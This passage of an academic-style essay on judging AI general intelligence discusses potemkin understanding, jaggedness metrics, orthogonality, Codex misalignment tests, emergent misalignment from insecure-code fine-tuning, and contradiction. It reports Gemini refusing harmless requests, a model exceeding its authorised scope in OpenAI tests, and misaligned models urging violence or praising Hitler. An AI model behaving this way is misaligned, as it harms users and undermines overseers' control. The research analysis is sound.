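The guarantee covers only interpretations in $F_h$. A language model might have the interpretation in the last row, which passes the keystone but gets the 5-8-5 poem wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend. An exam designed for people is a valid test of models if models misunderstand things only in the ways that people do, and nobody had shown that they do.

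Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. Each model had to define a concept, recognise examples of it, write one on request and edit one. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, the models still got 40% of both the writing and the editing tasks wrong. They were wrong a little over a quarter of the time when recognising examples, which the paper reports as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means no better than flipping a coin. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

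Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to produce an example of a concept and later, in a separate query, to judge whether it was an example of that concept. On a scale where 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means agreement no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04. They conclude that models hold conflicting notions of the same concept. This fits GPT-4o well but fits DeepSeek-R1 less well, because DeepSeek-R1's answers were almost always consistent, yet it still failed 39% of the writing tasks and 52% of the editing tasks. It may have consistently misunderstood the concepts, or it may have understood them but lacked the skill to apply them.

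In an automated version of the test, a model writes new questions about a concept, answers them and then grades answers to them. The failure rate was even higher, at 0.62 on the scale where 1 is chance. For example, Claude 3.5 correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, and then rejected its own answer. Mancoridis and colleagues call the 0.62 figure a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model might also approve wrong answers. But that assumes every disagreement is a misunderstanding, and some may be slips like those people make when marking homework.

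The weakest part of the study is the comparison with people. The argument requires that someone who can define a concept can also use it, and Mancoridis and colleagues support this only with examples of mistakes that, in their judgement, no one who understood the concept would make. They are probably right about haiku. But for the sunk-cost fallacy, the models had to classify posts from a Reddit forum, with experts supplying the answers, and many students who can recite the definition might do badly at that too. Mancoridis and colleagues concede that we might not trust a student who can state the quadratic formula until she has applied it a few times. When they required correct applications as well as a definition, the models' later performance improved only modestly. This helps their case against the models but doesn't show how people would have done.

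The logical point still holds despite these doubts. Chen and colleagues rely heavily on Olympiad medals and exam results in their case for AGI, but such results are weaker evidence when a system can misunderstand in ways no examiner has thought of.

### Intelligence without a single scale

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, accept that AI systems fail in ways people don't, but deny that this shows the systems lack general intelligence. In their view, critics assume that intelligence is like a ladder, with narrow AI on the lower rungs, people in the middle and superintelligence at the top. If that were right, a system that made a mistake too basic for any human to make would have to be less intelligent than us.

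Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. But they reject combining performance across all goals and environments into a single score. There are countless kinds of goals and environments, and for any way of weighting them, another is about as plausible and gives a very different result. In the example with three environments, systems A and B swapped ranks when the weights changed. On Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view, generality comes in degrees along many dimensions, and a system can be far above people on some and far below them on others.

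Some writers call a mind "familiar" to the extent that it works or behaves like ours, and "strange" to the extent that it doesn't. An octopus is stranger than a dog, and an AI system, which did not evolve and has no body to feed, is stranger than either. These writers expect even a very capable strange intelligence to fail sometimes at things that seem obvious to us. They add that people look incompetent by the standards of other creatures, because we can't detect electrical fields in water or talk to dolphins by echolocation, and that it would be unfair to count this against our intelligence.

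### Altered photographs and optical illusions

Their main example is the adversarial image. Someone changes a photograph too slightly for people to notice, and a program that had classified the original correctly gives the altered version an absurd label. In 2015 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues took this as a sign that such programs had not learned the real concepts and had instead built "a Potemkin village that works well on naturally occurring data". Mancoridis and colleagues used the same metaphor ten years later.

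Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer the explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, a 2019 paper by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues. They describe the altered image as having changed in a significant way that the program detects but people can't see. Ilyas and colleagues found in experiments that image-recognition programs respond consistently to such features. The program is therefore applying a regular method to information that we lack, and its method usually gives the same answers as ours. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare this to flight, which evolved separately in different lineages. Different wings have different weaknesses, but those weaknesses don't show that an animal can't fly.

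They then argue that people make such mistakes too. People see optical illusions, which might look ridiculous to a creature that didn't, and nobody treats this as evidence that people lack general intelligence. So a bizarre mistake shows that a system has a blind spot, but doesn't by itself show how intelligent the system is overall.

This argument is persuasive about adversarial images, but they are an unusually convenient example for it. Researchers make them with special procedures, so an ordinary user is unlikely to come across one by accident. This weakness would not count against a system on Hassabis's test, at least in the version about flaws that are easy to find. The weakness shown by the kiwi problem would, because anyone can type an irrelevant detail into a question, and most people do so without meaning to.

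Consistency also proves less than Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest. Mitchell describes a network that learned to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones but relied partly on whether the photograph contained a ruler, because doctors had more often placed rulers beside malignant lesions. The network responded consistently to a real feature of the photographs, but that feature came from how they were taken and not from the skin. Its accuracy would presumably fall in a clinic that placed rulers beside every lesion. A strange method deserves credit if it keeps working when circumstances change, and its consistency doesn't show whether it will.

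### Failures that would still count

On Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view, mistakes can still show that a system lacks general intelligence, though critics may feel that this is impossible if every mistake can be a blind spot. Their conclusion covers failure on "a single task or small range of tasks", and they accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. A system that failed at most tasks would still lack generality, however one weighted them.

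It is hard to decide what counts as a small range of tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel acknowledge that there is no definitive way to sort tasks into kinds, and without one nobody can count them. The mistake with the kiwis can be described as a failure on word problems with an irrelevant clause, which seems to be a single peculiar task, or as a failure to ignore information that doesn't matter, which seems to be a requirement of nearly every task, from diagnosis to cooking. Only further tests can show which description is accurate, so a critic who finds such a failure has a reason to investigate but can't yet conclude that the system is not a general intelligence.

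Chilson and Schwitzgebel make their claim in a weaker and a stronger form. In their summary, they say that bizarre errors on their own "do not demonstrate" that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. In their conclusion, they say that sceptics cannot justifiably use such an error "as evidence" at all. The weaker claim is right, but the stronger one goes too far, because a failure is still some evidence if narrow systems fail in that way more often than general ones do. Finding that a system has *some* silly failure is almost no evidence, since both kinds of system would have one.

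They also treat generality as relative to the goals and environments of interest. So a company that claims its system can do everything a bookkeeper does can't excuse a wrong total by saying the system has an unfamiliar kind of mind.

### Whether people would pass

At Davos, Hassabis said that a general intelligence must have all human cognitive capabilities, "and I mean all", including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. That standard may exclude humans, since no individual has all of those capabilities, which is why Chen and colleagues don't require mastery of everything. Trivial flaws in human perception are also easy to find. If you draw two equal lines, one with arrowheads pointing outwards and the other with arrowheads pointing inwards, most people will say that one is longer.

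The reply is that people can work around illusions. Someone who doubts her eyes can measure the lines, and the illusion doesn't stop her from building a table. But this defends people by showing that their flaws are limited and manageable, and a defender of AI may argue the same way. GPT-4o did notice that its poem failed to rhyme, though the comparison would be stronger if it had then fixed the poem.

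Demanding no more unevenness than people show would be fairer than demanding none. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure it. They say that people are jagged too, since nobody is equally good at everything, so they use averages over many people as the baseline. For each task they calculate

$$z_i=\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

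where $x_i$ is the system's score, $\mu_i$ is the human average and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores vary. They limit $z_i$ to a range such as −3 to 3, so that one superhuman skill doesn't swamp the rest. The jaggedness index is the spread of these numbers around their mean $\bar z$ over $N$ tasks:

$$J=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\bar z)^2}$$

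The illustration uses only two tasks, a mathematics contest and a set of visual puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 1.02 below it on the puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored above the human average on both, by 2.29 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.47 on the puzzles, which gives an index of 0.91.

The index also applies to individual people. If the two skills have a correlation of 0.5 across the population and scores follow a bell curve, about 7% of people would be at least as uneven as Gemini 3 Pro, and about 0.3% at least as uneven as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro's unevenness is therefore unusual but within the human range. However, this comparison understates it, because the mathematics baseline comes from expert contestants and the puzzle baseline does not. Measured against the general public,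 Gemini 3 Pro's mathematics score would probably reach the limit of 3. Its index would then be about 1.27, and only about 1% of people would be that uneven.

Two tasks are far too few to judge either model, and a low index is not a sign of intelligence, since a system that was equally bad at everything would score 0. But the method shows that requiring consistency need not exclude people, as long as the required degree of evenness is one that most people reach.

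### What to check after a bizarre mistake

Someone who has found a mistake that no person would make should first find out how widely the system fails. For the kiwi problem, this means putting an irrelevant detail in a recipe, a train timetable or a contract instead. Comparing each with a harmless version, like the twins that Qu and Gomes wrote, shows whether the detail distracts the system or the system just does worse on longer texts. If it fails only with fruit, the failure matters little. A mistake caused by the way software splits words into tokens may also be narrow, but someone still has to check.

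The next question is whether the failure persists. Rewording the problem, giving the system more room to work and trying several times will rule out accidental failures. Providing worked examples is a harder test, and several of the models in the Apple study failed it. It also matters whether the failure persists in later versions of the system, but this has to be tested with new problems. The problem about Oliver's kiwis has been public since 2024, so a model that now gives the correct answer, 190, may have learned only to ignore small kiwis.

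The most important check is whether a system that makes such a mistake also does badly on related tasks. A colour-blind electrician can't tell some wires apart by sight, but he can read the labels, and the rest of his work doesn't suffer. An electrician who couldn't tell which facts about a circuit mattered would be bad at nearly everything the job involves. A tester can list tasks that seem to need the same ability and see whether the system does worse on them than on other tasks of similar difficulty. If it does, the critic has found a missing ability, and under any definition of general intelligence that requires breadth, the gap matters more the more tasks need that ability.

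## Judging biased, offensive and disobedient outputs

The wrong kiwi total would be wrong in any society, but people object to many other AI outputs because they break a norm, such as fairness, decency or doing as one is told. A reference letter that praises a woman's warmth may contain no false sentence, and an insult is not a miscalculation. Before treating such an output as evidence about intelligence, a critic has to separate the broken norm from any mistake that came with it.

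### Keep the facts and change the norm

We can usually tell an error from a broken norm by imagining a society whose norms approve of what the system did, while keeping the facts of the case fixed, including what the user asked for. The system made an error if its output would still be wrong there, and only broke a norm if nobody there could fault it.

The test separates the two senses of "bias" in the nursing example. Saying that half of nurses are women, when nine in ten are, is wrong in every society. Marking down the male applicant is unfair by our norms, but employers in a society that reserved nursing for women would see nothing wrong with it.

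The references for the two engineers need more care, because a single letter can contain both faults. Suppose that neither engineer's record mentions warmth. Then the system invented the woman's warmth, which is an error under any norm. Only this invention counts directly against the system's ability, because leaving out her designs makes no false statement, and a society that valued women mainly for their manners would think it a good letter.

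The test doesn't measure how serious a fault is. An engineer can lose her job because of an unfair letter, while a wrong percentage may harm nobody. The test also doesn't imply that norms are arbitrary, since someone who thinks everyone ought to be fair can still imagine a society that is mistaken about fairness.

Accuracy is a norm too, and some society might prefer flattering falsehoods, so the test works only if one changes the norms of conduct and keeps the standard of accuracy fixed. Accuracy should be treated differently because the disputed definitions of general intelligence all measure success at tasks, and success at a factual question means answering it correctly.

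Disobedience is harder to classify, because an undone task looks the same whether the system could not do it or would not.

### Intelligence and goals

The best-known argument that intelligence doesn't guarantee good conduct is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, from *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake. One of Bostrom's examples is an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Such an AI might plan brilliantly and still have no reason to be polite unless politeness helped it count.

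Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system could not hold complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

The thesis is about what is possible, so it refutes the claim that an offensive output is logically incompatible with intelligence, but it doesn't show how often the two occur together. For example, a person of any height can have any income, yet taller people earn slightly more on average. To use offensive outputs as evidence against intelligence, a critic would have to show that less capable systems produce them more often.

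### Trying to help and being able to

Even if intelligence and goals can vary separately, anyone judging a particular output still has to decide which of them explains it. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) calls an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. In his example, an assistant goes to buy apples for his employer without realising that she prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned because he was trying to get her what she wanted. Teaching him her tastes would make him a better assistant but not a more aligned one.

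On this definition, some offensive outputs are failures of ability. Suppose a system tells a widow a joke about funerals because it expects this to cheer her up. Christiano accepts that an aligned AI can make moral and psychological errors, so he would count this system as aligned but mistaken about her. A company that defends an offensive chatbot by saying the chatbot meant well is therefore admitting that the chatbot lacked some competence.

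Christiano concedes that his definition is imprecise, partly because it is unclear what it means for an AI system to have a motive. He thinks it is a mistake to equate a system's motives with whatever its training optimised. Evolution optimised people for reproduction, but that doesn't make reproducing as much as possible their motive.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), in which OpenAI described its programming model Codex, offers a test that depends less on motives. A model is misaligned if it produces B when the user would prefer A, and it is able to do both of the following:

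- produce A instead;
- tell when the user wants A and when the user wants B.

A model that can't produce A is merely incompetent, and elicitation can show whether it can.

The OpenAI researchers applied this test to Codex with 158 programming problems. They placed three worked examples before each problem, which were either correct or contained subtle bugs, such as a count that is off by one. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, which showed that it could do better. Telling it to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. The researchers suggest that because Codex was trained to continue text, it tends to continue bad code with more bad code. They expected it to continue biased code with biased code for the same reason.

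The gap between the best code Codex could write and the code it did write grew with model size, so on this task more capable models did not behave better.

The experiment supports the first condition better than the second. The researchers assumed, but did not show, that they could easily train Codex to recognise the instruction to write correct code. The buggy examples might also have confused the model too much for it to write good code. The researchers thought this unlikely, since the public code Codex learned from is full of similar bugs.

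The engineers' letters meet the first condition, because the man's letter shows that the system can describe the designs in an identical record. To check the second condition, the manager can show the system both letters and ask which one a fair-minded employer would object to, and why. If it answers correctly, the system is probably misaligned by the Codex test. But a critic who calls it misaligned also concedes that it could have written a fair letter.

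### Gemini's soldiers and Grok's posts

If conduct and ability are separate, developers should be able to change one without changing the other much, and two companies seem to have done this by accident.

In February 2024, users found that Google's Gemini would draw German soldiers of 1943 as Black or Asian. It did much the same with America's founding fathers, and Google soon stopped it from generating pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a Google senior vice-president, explained on the company's blog that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Gemini had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

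If a user asks only for "a doctor", a doctor of any race fits the facts, and whether the system should vary the race depends on one's norms. But if a user wants a typical German soldier of 1943, the pictures that caused the scandal would be factually wrong even in a society that valued variety above everything else. They were errors even though a rule about conduct caused them.

The images are weak evidence that the model could not draw a plausible soldier, and better evidence that the product could not identify which requests the rule suited. This is a limitation, but a narrower one than ignorance of history.

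Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, caused a worse scandal in July 2025. It posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed an update that had been active for 16 hours, in code separate from the underlying language model. The company said the update included instructions not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct and to reflect the tone of the posts Grok was answering, which led it to echo extremist posts. xAI removed the code.

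If xAI's account is right, the same network wrote acceptable posts before the update and vile ones while it was active, and nothing suggests that its knowledge of subjects such as chemistry declined. But xAI had an interest in clearing its model, so its explanation deserves less trust than an experiment would. Grok's praise of Hitler broke a norm, but it also suggested that people with Jewish surnames tend to be behind anti-white activism, which is factually false whatever a society's norms.

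### Training a model to misbehave

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues ran such an experiment, fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes their training data as 6,000 requests for Python code with answers that contained security flaws. The trained model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to get money quickly and advocated eradicating humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

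The rate of misaligned answers depended on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, and 6% on 48 questions that they had registered in advance. Training on secure code did not cause the broader misalignment, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). When Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, most of the broader misalignment disappeared, so the faults in the code alone can't explain the change in behavior.

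Domingues and colleagues checked whether models also lose ability when this happens. They trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including abuse, deception and discrimination. They left out questions on the subject of the training. For each kind they calculated

$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r}$$

where $r$ is the rate of misbehaviour before training and $r'$ the rate afterwards. A model that went from 10% to 37% would score 0.3, because its rate rose by 27 points out of a possible 90. They measured ability separately, with tests of science knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets, with the last two columns in percentage points.

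| Model | Rise in misbehaviour | Change in ability | Change in share of coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

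After training, Llama-3.3-70B behaved much worse but lost less than two points of ability. Gemma-3-12B also behaved worse, but its ability rose slightly. Ministral-3-14B's behaviour changed the most, and it also lost the most ability, so part of its apparent misbehaviour may be incompetence, as Domingues and colleagues warn.

The last column fits less well with a clean separation between ability and behaviour. Qwen3-8B did slightly better on the ability tests, but the share of its answers that made sense fell by more than 25 percentage points. Domingues and colleagues regard this as a side effect of the training, because models that lost more coherence did not consistently misbehave more. They also scored misbehaviour only in coherent answers. Even so, a user would find Qwen3-8B less useful after the training, as well as nastier.

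They also asked their own models the eight questions from the original experiment. After training on insecure code, the average rate of misaligned answers was 0%, so 20% is not a general rate of emergent misalignment.

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, found a sharper contrast in two smaller models. After training on answers in the style of an evil character, the models showed clear malice, but their scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, hardly changed. After training on incorrect advice, they showed almost no malice, but their scores fell across subjects. This is strong evidence that conduct and knowledge can change separately. It comes from only two models, however, and Wang and colleagues obtained a different result with GPT-4o, which became broadly misaligned after training on incorrect advice. When asked for quick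 ways to make money, one version trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They found a pattern of activity they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the misaligned versions. Training on 200 harmless examples then completely removed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Two hundred examples are very unlikely to have taught the model to answer ordinary questions decently, so it must have kept that ability.

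*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), by contrast, argues that harmful fine-tuning weakens a model's ability to keep different characters distinct and consistent. When fine-tuned models played various personas and rated statements on a scale, their answers moved towards the extremes and became less stable when the same persona answered the same question again. If this is right, a misaligned model may do worse at tasks such as writing a novel's dialogue or predicting how different customers will respond. A critic could fairly count that loss against the model, but would have to measure it directly, because an offensive answer doesn't show how large it is.

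### A model that exceeded its authority

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* attributes the decision to safety concerns. It also reports OpenAI's account that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had exceeded its authority in almost half of test cases, while GPT-6 Astra had not done so in any security evaluation. These figures come from OpenAI's own tests, and a system may behave differently in tests that others design.

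OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for exceeding its authority, not for being unable to do the work. Such disobedience can even be evidence of ability, because it can take considerable skill, for example to find a way around a barrier. If the model understood the limits it crossed and could have done the task within them, it was misaligned by the Codex test. If it couldn't work out what it had permission to do, it lacked an ability that almost every office job requires. The reports don't establish which happened or give a failure rate, so critics can't yet use the case as evidence against the model's intelligence.

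### Stereotypes that cause errors

Conduct and ability are harder to separate when a stereotype leads to a false answer. If a system reads "The surgeon told the porter that she had finished the operation" and concludes that the porter operated, it has probably relied on an unfair association between surgeons and men. It has also misread the sentence, which is a mistake whatever a society considers fair.

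Relying on group averages can make a system's guesses more accurate. Suppose a system has to guess the sex of 1,000 nurses, about 900 of whom are women, and knows nothing else about them. If it guesses "woman" every time, it will be wrong about 100 times, whereas tossing a coin would make it wrong about 500 times. A society might still forbid such guesses, and the system would then break a norm by making them. But if a letter mentions "Mr Hughes, the nurse" and the system then calls him "she", it has ignored the evidence, which is a failure of ability.

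Stereotypes can also make computer programs fail. The Codex researchers found that the model could write code whose structure reflected stereotypes about gender, class and the form of people's names. For example, requiring both a first name and a surname is a bug even to a programmer with no interest in fairness, because the program can't register people who have only one name, as many Indonesians do.

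Such errors count against a system's ability like any others, and they may be widespread, because one association can affect translations, medical summaries and job applications. Researchers also need to be careful when they measure unfairness. Domingues and colleagues scored discrimination by comparing answers with a reference answer, but acknowledge that a wrong answer may reflect lost knowledge instead of a change in disposition.

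### Requests that the system misunderstands

A system can also seem disobedient because it misunderstood the request. If it misreads the ordinary technical term "kill" as a sign of planned violence and refuses to explain how to kill a frozen computer program, it may look too scrupulous. Some of Gemini's refusals in 2024 were apparently of this kind, since Raghavan said the model had wrongly interpreted harmless prompts as sensitive.

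A user can check whether a system understood a request by asking it to restate the request before acting. If the restatement is wrong, the system probably did not understand. If it is right and the system still does something else, the problem is more likely to be its conduct. The check is imperfect because a system may restate its instructions correctly and then lose track of them during a long task, so a tester can ask again just before the step where the system went wrong.

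The distinction between what a system is trying to do and what it is able to do stops making sense for very weak systems. Christiano gives the example of an assistant that can't recognise its employer or communicate with her, and says it may not be meaningful to ask whether the assistant is aligned with her. Alignment in his sense therefore requires some minimum ability, though a system can have that ability without being aligned.

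### Philosophers who reject the separation

Some philosophers would deny that intelligence can be so independent of good conduct. Socrates held that people do wrong only out of ignorance. A modern argument for a similar conclusion has three premises: there are objective moral facts, a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover them, and anyone who fully understood them would be motivated to act on them. On this view, a cruel output shows that the system failed to understand something.

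Bostrom replies that the third premise is false if David Hume was right that beliefs can't motivate anyone without some desire. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, he argues, a strong enough desire could override them. He adds that a highly intelligent system might never acquire those beliefs, because it could be excellent at reasoning about means and ends but lack whatever faculty is needed to fully grasp moral facts.

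Bostrom responds similarly to an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to those that fall on a Tuesday. The man prefers great suffering on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but says the man could still be superb at planning and therefore highly intelligent.

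Both replies depend on a narrow meaning of "intelligence", which the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon criticised in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022). They argued that the orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, meaning skill at achieving given goals, while predictions of superintelligence are about general intelligence. An argument that relies on both, they concluded, can't treat the two as the same.

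Their point also matters for claims about AGI. Someone who claims that a system is generally intelligent can't excuse all its misconduct with a thesis that covers only reasoning about means and ends. People can also reflect on whether a goal is worth pursuing, and a critic may reasonably expect a general intelligence to be able to do the same.

Being able to reflect on goals is different from behaving well. An embezzler may be able to explain perfectly why embezzlement is wrong. A follower of Socrates would answer that the embezzler doesn't *really* understand, but would then have to say the same about everyone who has knowingly told a harmful lie. If that lack of understanding ruled out general intelligence, few people would qualify. A critic would do better to argue that the system cannot make moral judgements, which requires evidence about its judgements as well as its conduct.

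### Moral judgement as a skill

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, distinguish moral competence from moral agency and moral status, which people often confuse with it. Moral competence is the capacity to identify and evaluate morally relevant considerations and reach judgements that suit the situation. Moral agency is the capacity to act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for what one does. Moral status belongs to anything that others can wrong or harm. Of the three, only moral competence is plausibly a cognitive skill of the kind that general intelligence covers.

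Even that is disputed. Freire and colleagues say that if moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current language models don't have it. Models can still use morally relevant information well or badly, and Haas and colleagues have proposed a roadmap for testing how well they do. As Freire and colleagues summarise it, the roadmap identifies three main problems:

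- The facsimile problem is that a model may reproduce a moral argument from its training data without reasoning about the case.
- Moral multidimensionality means that a judgement depends on many interacting considerations, and that a competent judge must also recognise which details are irrelevant.
- Pluralism means that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and may have no stable view of its own.

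Freire and colleagues conclude that good answers to moral questions don't show that a model has the understanding that normally produces them. The same caution should apply to bad answers. If a model can write a fine moral argument without understanding it, it may also write an offensive post for reasons unrelated to its understanding of morality, such as the instructions xAI gave Grok. Freire and colleagues also cite research in which models failed to identify situations that violated human values. These failures are more direct evidence against moral competence, because the models were asked to recognise such situations.

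Pluralism raises the question of whose morality should decide the right answers. Testers can avoid part of this problem by asking the system to judge the same facts under different stated norms. For example, they can describe a doctor who tells a patient's brother about her illness without asking her. The doctor did nothing wrong if the rule is that families share all medical decisions, but he acted wrongly if the rule is that patients must consent first. Testers can therefore identify wrong answers without deciding which rule is better.

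The same method helps with the other two problems. Testers can invent rules, so that the system can't repeat a familiar argument, and can add details that shouldn't matter, such as the patient's surname. This doesn't test all of moral competence, because people often have to weigh considerations without a stated rule. But a system that fails many of these questions, even with a fair chance to show what it can do, lacks a skill that a definition of general intelligence might require. If a system passes them and can explain what is unfair about the engineer's reference, writing such a reference is evidence about its alignment, not evidence that it lacks moral understanding.

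## Judging contradictions between a system's statements

A contradiction is easier to detect than most bad outputs because it can be found without knowing the right answer. If a system calls the woman's reference fair in the morning and unfair in the afternoon, at least one of its answers is wrong. Some philosophers think contradictions are more serious than other mistakes, because a speaker who contradicted herself often enough would have no beliefs.

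### Davidson's argument from interpretation

The best-known argument of this kind comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson. We need to know what a stranger believes to work out what her words mean, and vice versa. Davidson thought we could escape this circle only by assuming that she is mostly consistent and mostly right about obvious things, which philosophers call the principle of charity. If she says "ba" whenever it rains, we guess that "ba" means rain, but the guess would be worthless if she were just as likely to think it was raining on a dry day.

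For Davidson, then, only something largely rational can have beliefs at all. When someone says "It's raining and it isn't", we suppose that she means drizzle rather than that she believes a contradiction. The philosopher Henry Jackman quotes Davidson as holding that nothing a person said or did could justify attributing a "straightforwardly and obviously contradictory belief" to her.

A critic of AI can use this to argue that a system that constantly contradicts itself is not largely rational, so it has no beliefs and therefore is not a general intelligence. But Davidson did not claim that general intelligence requires beliefs, and several definitions of general intelligence don't support that claim. Legg and Hutter's formula, for example, counts only the reward that an agent collects, so someone who uses it can accept everything Davidson said about belief and still call the system intelligent.

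Davidson also didn't think one contradiction was enough. In *Problems of Rationality* (2004), he accepts that people are sometimes irrational by their own standards, as when they deceive themselves. Marcia Cavell's introduction to the book explains how he avoids saying that they believe a contradiction. He distinguishes between accepting a contradictory proposition and accepting each of two contradictory propositions separately, in parts of the mind that are partly independent. A man may believe he is a careful driver and also remember all six of his accidents, as long as he never considers the two together. Most of his other beliefs still have to fit together, or we could not say what he believes about driving. On this view, a critic has to show that contradictions run through most of what a system says, and the transcript about 91 doesn't come close to showing that.

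Davidson had a separate objection to judging machines by typed conversation. The conversation may show that a machine uses a language's grammar correctly, but the interpreter can't see what things in the world cause the machine's answers, so she can't tell whether it means anything by them. If he was right, even a perfectly consistent transcript would not show that a machine thinks, and a contradiction in it would make little difference.

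Other philosophers reject the requirement itself. O'Brien, in *Gullible Yet Intelligible*, argues that we can make sense of inconsistent thinkers. Davidson's influence has declined since the 1970s and 1980s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Donald Davidson*, so a critic who relies on his premise has to defend it.

### Why finite minds contradict themselves

Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, asked how rational a creature must be to have beliefs and desires, and complained that philosophers had too readily accepted idealised answers. An ideally rational creature would have no inconsistent beliefs. One way to check beliefs for inconsistency is to try every combination of true and false for the statements that make them up, looking for one that makes all the beliefs true. With 100 independent statements there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A machine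 that checked a billion billion combinations per second would need about 40,000 years. Other methods are far faster on many problems, but no known method is fast on all of them, and people have many more than 100 beliefs.

Cherniak's alternative, minimal rationality, requires a creature to draw some of the useful conclusions from its beliefs and to remove some of the inconsistencies among them. The limits of memory alone make it unrealistic to require more. Cherniak (1983) argued that human forgetfulness bears directly on basic philosophical questions. For example, a woman who knows that her passport expires in March may book a flight abroad for April because she doesn't recall the expiry date when she chooses the flight.

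A creature that never removed an inconsistency, however obvious, would not be minimally rational. In *Criteria of Rationality and the Problem of Logical Sloth*, Kukla states a similar minimum, that we must eliminate incoherencies among our beliefs once we are aware of them. He adds that this minimum gives us no reason to condemn someone who refuses to look for them.

Some inconsistency may even be reasonable. In 1965 the logician David Makinson described an author who believes every statement in her book but writes in the preface that it must contain mistakes. Her beliefs can't all be true, yet each of them seems justified. Suppose that the book makes 300 statements, that she is 99% sure of each, and that their errors are independent. The probability that all of them are true is

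$$0.99^{300}\approx 0.049$$

She should therefore be about 95% sure that at least one statement is false. She could make her beliefs consistent only by giving up a well-supported statement or by denying that she makes mistakes. Johnston (2022) similarly holds in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning* that it is generally better to draw on an inconsistent set of beliefs than to force the whole system to be consistent.

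The excuse in the author's preface applies only to contradictions spread over many statements. Someone who is 99% sure of each of two statements can be at most 2% sure that at least one of them is false. So the excuse doesn't cover a system that says 91 is prime and then writes it as 7 times 13.

### How often people contradict themselves

Experiments show that some contradictions are common even between people's answers to two short questions. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read the same options described as deaths: 400 people would die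 under the first programme, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently had they read the other version.

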